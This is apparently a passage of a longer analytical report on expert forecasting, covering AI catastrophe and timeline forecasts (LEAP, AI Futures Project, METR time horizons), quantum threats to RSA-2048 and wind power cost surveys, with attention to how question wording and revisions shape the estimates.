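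A question about government policy also nearly went out of date. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. If the question had been worded slightly more broadly, the suspension would have settled it.

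These examples are not a fair sample of LEAP's accuracy, because quick surprises attract more attention than slow ones. Most of the questions have not reached their deadlines. Still, in all three examples about AI's abilities, the forecasts erred in the same direction as the 2022 tournament's forecasts about AI benchmarks.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 also asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the experts' overall estimates, which were not conditional on either scenario.

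| What the experts assumed | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold, though still less than one percentage point.

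The separate estimates help to explain disagreements. Two people who both accept the figures in the table could still give overall estimates of 3% and 8% by 2100 because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Two others might agree about the speed but disagree about the danger. The overall estimates alone would not show the source of the disagreement. As with the epidemic forecasts, a reader who learns in 2028 that progress is rapid can also start from 10% instead of 5%.

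The table also allows a rough check on the disputed 23%. As in the epidemic survey, an expert's overall estimate should be the weighted average of her conditional ones. Suppose she gives the three median figures for 2030 and thinks moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress. If she gave rapid progress a 30% chance, that scenario alone would contribute 0.3%, and the others would have to contribute nothing. With at least 0.08% in every other case, the highest chance she can consistently give rapid progress is 24%:

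0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% = 0.30%

This limit is close to the 23% that the institute first reported as a probability, but her real belief could be much lower. The calculation treats the medians as one person's answers, but they may come from different experts. The institute could improve the calculation by running it on each panelist's own answers.

Conditioning has a weakness here because the slow and rapid worlds are again the scenarios that Bouchard criticised. If progress turns out slower than the slow scenario, or fast in software and slow in robotics, readers will not know which row of the table applies. Panelists who compare a slow and a rapid scenario may also feel obliged to rate the rapid one as riskier, just as the Delphi panel may have felt obliged to lower its estimates when it read the word "mitigations". Speed explains only part of the difference between the rows. An expert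 might expect rapid progress mainly in a world where companies race each other and cut corners on safety, and slowing AI down would not necessarily remove that danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total with slow progress is roughly 7%. Other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, then account for about 5% in both scenarios. Experts therefore seem to expect faster AI progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

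Without any assumption about AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Four years earlier, experts in the 2022 tournament had given 20% for an almost identical event, and AI had since advanced faster than many of them expected. Comparing the two figures provides hardly any evidence about how opinions changed, because the tournament's experts specialised in catastrophic risks, while LEAP's include economists and computer scientists with much broader interests.

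Wave 9 also helps explain the Delphi study's much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, although its threshold was more than a million deaths or the same $100 billion. That stricter threshold should have produced a lower number. The Delphi experts may have been more worried, or some may have added up five years of losses, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. The Delphi study's five-level form and its use of means instead of medians could also have raised the result.

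LEAP's organisers asked about benefits in a separate wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. In the May survey, a few weeks earlier, the same panel had associated rapid progress with five times the risk of catastrophe. A newspaper that covered only one of the two surveys would therefore report either the risks or the benefits that experts associated with the same scenario, but not both.

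## AI timelines revised every quarter

The AI Futures Project is much smaller than LEAP. Its handful of forecasters publish their own views and, in 2026, revised them about once a quarter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland, another member, is a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative.

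*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, yet still put 60% of the probability after 2027.

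### Six forecasts of three milestones

The group has changed which event it forecasts as well as the date.

- A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. On 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them.
- An automated coder is good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
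- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave the first dates for a superhuman coder. The dates for the other two milestones come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

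| Forecast made | Milestone | Median | Main source of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 | First forecast |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two models: 2029 and 2030, previously 2027 and 2028 | Model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Model and milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Mostly evidence |
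| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 | Model and milestone |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: 2027 | Evidence |

The revisions towards later dates came mostly from changes to the model. Lifland made the May 2025 changes after readers criticised the first version. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, because it was already later than his models' dates. The new milestone was also easier to reach, since it did not require an automated coder to be 30 times faster than anyone, so his median moved by more than two years on a like-for-like basis.

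One error was in the code of the April 2025 model, which assumed that AI would speed up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. If the speed-up grew from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, it should have been about 1.9 times at the halfway point, but the program calculated 3.1. Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction in December 2025 and estimate that the bug had shifted one model's median by about nine months.

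The April 2026 revision is harder to classify. New AI models had continued the fast recent trend, which is evidence about the world. The group had also switched to a new version of METR's tests, which gave a faster trend partly because it contained different tasks. And Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

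In November, Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher was about a year or more earlier than in August. The milestone was the same, so its definition cannot explain the change. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The April 2025 forecast had assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would deliberately slow development. Some later forecasts were less clear about this, and in August 2026 the group decided to make that assumption in all future forecasts.

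### How one assumption moves the date

The simpler of the two 2025 models started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, the level that public AI systems had reached by March of that year. The forecasters then estimated the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated how many doublings away it was. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

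They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay at about 4.5 months. Both gave a 40% to 45% chance that it would shrink, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the results from their median figures, without the model's adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

| Required time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
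|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The two forecasters' estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs differ 80-fold. This changes the forecast date by only eight months if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, but by much more if the doubling time is steady. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the rest shrink this way, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so the time horizon passes every finite length by December 2028. This helps explain how both forecasters got a median of 2027 from the model while disagreeing so much about its inputs.

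### Timing people to measure machines

METR first times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. One task in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that shows how each model's success rate falls as the human time rises. If a model's curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the model's time horizon is two hours. The model may finish such a task much faster.

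The standard curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

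The measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that inflates every model's time horizon by the same factor does not change how fast the horizons grow.

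A bigger problem is that the models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most of the tasks tested. Long tasks are expensive to time, so there are few of them, and the human times for them are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

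METR has responded by adding harder tasks, which creates a new difficulty. When it updated the collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) considered the new tasks an improvement but acknowledged that they slightly changed what was being estimated. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, or roughly 110 days, which is almost the same as the estimate from the first collection.

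METR's well-known figure of seven months described the whole period from 2019 to 2025, so the difference between it and 3.6 months doesn't mean that progress doubled in speed after March 2025. The same METR report also gave 3.5 months for models since 2024, though from only a few data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A forecaster's choice of which period to extrapolate from can matter more than the latest result.

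### An estimate that appears nine months late

The Delphi study appeared about nine months after its experts first answered. Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of two hours when the experts answer and that publication takes equally long. The growth over the delay is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time:

- At 3.6 months per doubling, 2^(9/3.6) is about 5.7, so the time horizon reaches 11.3 hours.
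- At 7 months per doubling, 2^(9/7) is about 2.4, so it reaches 4.9 hours.

At the 89-day doubling time from January 2026, the growth would be 8.4-fold. Changing METR's set of tasks therefore affects this calculation more than most experts would guess.

The experts presumably expected AI to improve, so only a departure from the pace they expected should change their risk estimates. Suppose an expert expected a doubling every seven months, but it took 3.6. The 5.7-fold growth that she expected to take 17.5 months took nine, so AI is 8.5 months ahead of her schedule. If her risk estimate depended only on AI's abilities, she should move her whole curve 8.5 months earlier. This could greatly change an estimate for 2028 but would barely change one for 2100. Multiplying her estimate by 5.7 instead would turn a 5% risk into 28% after nine months and an impossible 160% after 18.

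Most risks depend on other things too. A danger may stay near zero until AI can complete some critical task and then rise steeply, so that one doubling accounts for nearly all of the increase. Better AI can help defenders as well as attackers. In the biology trial, novices gained little from models that had beaten expert virologists on a written test. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

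Test results can be a poor guide to AI's abilities in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks and seldom come with an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's November tests, in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

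### Forecasts for 2025, scored

Epoch AI, a research group, has scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025, though nobody can yet score forecasts about superhuman AI researchers. AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project helped write up the results.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
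| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

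Forecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament and in several early results from LEAP, but adjusting every expert forecast upwards to correct for this would have made three of the five benchmark forecasts here worse. Two were almost exact, and the forecast for software repairs was already too high. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry.

These were not typical experts, though. AI Digest had found most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored at least as well as the others, so the results don't show that people who expect rapid progress make better forecasts. Epoch AI points out that one can expect benchmark scores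 to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will do everything people can. How much the scores reveal about this is one of the main disagreements between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines.

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey showed an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. That figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. Revenue also grew faster than these forecasters expected, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

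They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

### Is it worth revising so often?

AI Impacts found a 13-year shift between two surveys but could not tell which months' news had caused it. The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons with each revision, so readers can reject one reason and keep the rest of the forecast. It also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Estimates can need revision quickly. Most of the rise in METR's time horizons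 that the monthly panel forecast had happened before the survey closed.

Frequent revision also means reacting to noise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. That is nearly as much as the whole April revision. The revision still has value, because a trend through many models is steadier than any single result. Opinions also fluctuate without any news. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own dates with those in the update, then looked at the numbers again and withdrew the comparison, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

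The November revision depended heavily on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was accelerating the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's central estimate was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current extra speed, which would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At the bottom of the range, that figure would be less than 1.1, which would give little reason to revise the timeline.

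Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. When something that unlikely appears to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong, and they looked mainly for faults in the model. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors. That warning deserves to be taken seriously, since their 2025 bug went uncorrected for months.

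In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely accepted METR's findings, decided that people were updating too quickly. One objection concerns question wording. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made their work as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli doubts that they would have called themselves "1,100% more productive", although it means the same thing. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best AI, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's question compared the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, and the two companies' researchers may benefit differently. Still, the answers differ so much that self-reported speed-ups are a weak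 basis for revising a timeline.

Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which would explain some of the acceleration. Even a superhuman AI researcher might struggle to get the data it needs to master other fields. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about that step, which METR's report doesn't cover.

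Readers should not treat each new forecaster who revises a timeline as a separate confirmation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several prominent people who revised their timelines in November, many of them in response to the same METR report. Forecasters follow each other's work, and people who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to spend their time forecasting it. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that the updates go so heavily in one direction. A forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date next quarter should move now, so over many quarters revisions should go in both directions. The AI Futures Project's revisions fit this pattern better than most, since it moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

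The precision of these forecasts is their least convincing feature. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's estimate, it gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, working on the same question at the same time, had a combined median of 2033, five years after Jurkovic's. A quarterly revision of a few months is small compared with these differences, and readers who have to plan for the technology would lose little by ignoring it. A revision of a year or more for the same milestone, as in November, is worth acting on even if half of it later turns out to be noise.

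Some forecasters expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz notes that there are many sceptics, and Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely. Erdil has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil and Lifland disagree partly about what benchmark scores mean, so another quarter of rapidly rising scores would not settle their dispute.

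## Repeated surveys on quantum computers and wind power

Experts on quantum computers have answered nearly the same question every year since 2019, and experts on wind power answered similar questions in 2015 and 2020. Like AI researchers, many of them were forecasting a technology they helped develop. Each new wind farm provides more data on the cost of wind power, but nobody has yet built the kind of quantum computer the surveys ask about.

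### When a quantum computer could break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption method. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, which has about 617 digits. Ordinary computers would take far too long, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani survey experts about such a computer for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risks. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks.

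Even a distant date can matter now, because an attacker can store encrypted messages until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Mosca's rule is to add the years the data must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the encryption. If a hospital needs ten years of secrecy and seven years to switch, a quantum computer that arrives within 17 years could expose data that must still be secret.

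Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, asked how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. The survey asked only this fixed-years question, so nobody knows whether a fixed-probabilities version would produce earlier dates, as that wording did among AI researchers. The fixed-years form does let respondents express lasting doubt. One respondent never went above 50%, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or found out what prevents it.

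Experts choose one of seven probability bands for each period. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once with the lowest value in each band and once with the highest.

| Answer | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Experts choosing it for 10 years, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
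| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |

The two averages for 2024 are 19% and 34%. The gap between them reflects the width of the bands and doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed. Ten of the 32 experts account for more than nine-tenths of the lower average, while 22 chose a band below 30%. The five-year figures are even more lopsided. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, report that the higher average rose from 11% to 14% in a year. But three experts account for about half of that 14%, and 18 of the 32 called the event extremely unlikely.

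Wide bands also exaggerate small changes in opinion. When an expert moves from 29% to 31%, the answer crosses into the middle band, and the lowest probability assigned to it jumps from 5% to 30%. Mosca and Piani acknowledge this problem. They made the lower bands narrow because, for a very damaging event, a rise from under 1% to over 1% matters more than a rise from 30% to 35%. Their reason is sensible, but forensic clinicians gave lower probabilities when their scale had finer steps at the bottom, and experts could do the same here. In 2024 Mosca and Piani also invited exact numbers, but only 12 experts gave them.

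The labels can mislead too. Mosca and Piani call the higher average "optimistic", which makes sense for people who want to build a quantum computer but not for a bank that fears one. A similar confusion arose over a study for the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. In the mailing-list discussion *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), Kaveh Bashiri explained that "conservative" was used in the study from the viewpoint of quantum researchers, to mean that such machines would very probably exist within 16 years. A security expert would take a conservative estimate to mean the earliest date worth worrying about.

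### Seven editions of one question

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* found that both ten-year averages had risen in each edition since 2019. They fell in the institute's *2022 Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, partly recovered in its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and reached a record high in the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026.

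| Edition | Experts answering | Within 10 years | Within 15 years, lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46 | 17% to about 33% | 38% |
| 2022 | 40 | 10% to 27% | 31% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17% to 31% | 33% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% to 34% | 39% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% to 49% | 51% |

(The 33% for 2021 is a calculation from the published counts.)

These periods move forward with each edition. "Within 10 years" meant by 2031 in the 2021 survey and by 2035 in the 2025 survey, so an expert whose expected date never changed should have given a higher probability each year. One respondent told the institute in 2023 that they had deliberately given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, which makes the expected date a year later each time.

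The record disappears when the surveys are compared for the same calendar year, because the 2025 panel was slightly less confident about the mid-2030s than the 2021 panel. The 2021 panel's lower average was 38% for 2036. The 2025 panel's was 28% for 2035 and 51% for 2040, which gives about 33% for 2036 if the probability rises steadily between those years. In a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the consultant Ivezic (2026) writes that Mosca and Piani noticed this pattern. They attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, and warn against reading it as a slowdown in the technology.

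Changes in who answered have also distorted the series. From 2019 to 2021, the whole panel's ten-year estimate rose, but the estimate of the 21 people who had answered every survey fell. In 2022, the whole panel's estimate fell, but the 20 remaining regular respondents gave their highest ten-year answers so far, measured by their average position on the seven-step scale.

The jump in 2025 may have a similar cause. The higher average rose by 15 points, and one of the 26 respondents moving from "unlikely" to "about 50%" would raise it by only 1.5, so Ivezic exaggerates in arguing that two or three people changing bands could produce a dramatic headline. Still, if the 2024 and 2025 panels were separate random samples, the rise would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Comparing only the people who answered both times would be a better test. The lower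 average rose by nine points, from 19% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, not from 14% as Ivezic reports.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody is known to have done so. This is weak evidence against his estimate, because he gave six chances in seven that it would not happen. If he had learned nothing else since, his chance for 2031 should now be about 42%, which is the 36 percentage points he placed between 2026 and 2031 divided by the 86% chance he gave that RSA-2048 would remain unbroken through 2026. The 2025 panel gave 28% to 49% for 2035, so it expects a machine that can break RSA-2048 later than Mosca did.

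### A machine that keeps shrinking on paper

Engineers can also estimate how large the machine would have to be. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors so often that designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assumed that physical qubits sit on a flat grid, interact only with their neighbours and fail about once in 1,000 operations. They concluded that 20 million such qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate 20-fold.

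| | 2019 design | 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | Under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | About 6,200 | About 1,400 |
| Toffoli gates (a costly basic operation) | 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | Under a week |

Gidney's newer design saves qubits partly by doing more operations over a longer time, but Mosca and Piani's survey question is about a machine that finishes in under 24 hours. The design needs about nine separate runs on average. Nine machines working in parallel could probably finish within a day, but together they would need up to nine million qubits. Under the survey's time limit, the saving since 2019 is therefore closer to half than to 95%. An expert who remembers only "under a million qubits" could easily overlook this.

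Ivezic reports that a later paper, on the Pinnacle Architecture, lowered the requirement below 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions. The design uses quantum low-density parity-check codes, which need fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit but may require connections between distant qubits. The paper was among several important results that appeared in the weeks after the 2025 survey closed. Some of the technical evidence behind the 28% to 49% range was therefore already out of date when the survey was published.

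These reductions should bring the machine closer, but how much closer depends on the hardware. If the largest usable machines doubled in size every two years, a 20-fold smaller requirement would bring the date forward by almost nine years. The panel's estimates for the mid-2030s have not changed as much as that would imply. Some experts had expected the reduction. One wrote in the 2021 survey that within a few years theorists would quite likely solve the problem of needing so many physical qubits, perhaps with drawbacks in other respects. Experts who had already counted on such progress had no reason to change their forecasts when it came. Others may think the main obstacle is building reliable qubits and connecting them, however many the design requires.

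*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, found that hardware models and expert surveys still differ by roughly a decade on when a quantum computer capable of threatening them will arrive. Its own forecast covers both sets of dates, with most of the probability centred on the 2040s and a real chance of arrival within ten years.

### Threats the question leaves out

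Mosca and Piani asked specifically about breaking RSA-2048 so that every expert would have the same event in mind. A broader question, such as "When will we have useful quantum computers?", could refer to very different machines. The specific wording makes answers easier to compare, but a bank needs to ask more than this to find out when its encryption will become unsafe.

The survey omits elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method. To break it, an attacker has to find a secret number that connects two points on a curve, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Ivezic estimates that this takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA. Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the focus on RSA-2048 is materially misguided because elliptic-curve methods are likely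 to fail much earlier. Organisations that rely on these methods could therefore have less time than they would expect from the survey.

Secret work also makes the survey question difficult, because experts must estimate when anyone will build the machine but can base their answers only on the progress they know about. In the 2025 edition, none of the respondents was based in China, and most of the 22 experts who commented thought that covert research could change the timeline by two years or more.

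Attacks on encryption may not require a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods used on the internet. The companies withheld the attacks and did not name the methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). The Financial Times found that RSA-2048 remains unbroken, according to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026).

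The announcement therefore does not settle the survey's question or show that its forecasts were wrong. Without the details, outsiders cannot estimate how soon anyone could use the weaknesses in a real attack. But both companies brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, for a reason that Mosca and Piani's question does not cover. Treating the survey as an estimate of the total risk to encryption repeats the mistake of overlooking causes missing from a fault tree. Suppose there is a 28% chance that a quantum computer will break an organisation's encryption within ten years and an independent 10% chance that a mathematical attack will. The total chance of a break is then 1 − 0.72 × 0.90, or about 35%.

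A survey could also delay the event it predicts by persuading people to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist who answered the 2024 survey, pointed out that once the world has switched, governments and sponsors will have less reason to pay for a machine that breaks the old encryption.

### Wind power, five years apart

Forecasts of wind power costs are easier to check. Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 experts in 2015 for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), and repeated the survey with 140 experts in 2020 for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). Both surveys asked about the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a wind farm over all the electricity it will produce. The ranges in the table cover the median forecasts for wind farms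 on land, fixed to the seabed and floating at sea.

| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Costs in 2014 | Costs in 2019 |
| Expected fall in the medium term | 24% to 30% by 2030 | 17% to 35% by 2035 |
| Expected fall by 2050 | 35% to 41% | 37% to 49% |

For wind farms on land, the 2015 panel expected costs in 2050 to be 65% of their 2014 level, and the 2020 panel expected them to be 63% of their 2019 level. The 2020 panel's forecast was about half the 2015 panel's in absolute terms, mostly because costs were already much lower in 2019 than in 2014. If it was half, costs in 2019 must have been about 52% of those in 2014. That is a fall of roughly 48% in five years, twice as much as the median expert had expected in 16.

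This calculation is approximate because the published figures are rounded and the two surveys defined their starting points differently, but the error in the 2015 forecast is still large. The experts surveyed in 2015 gave only a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030. By this calculation, the cost of onshore wind power had fallen that far more than a decade early.

The similar percentages also show how a forecast can depend on its starting figure. The first panel's long-run forecast was wrong mainly because costs fell so fast in the first five years. The second panel started from those lower costs and predicted a further decline of about the same percentage. Something similar happened when AI experts forecast the share of US work hours that AI would assist. The starting figure the experts had seen later doubled.

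### Experts against trend lines

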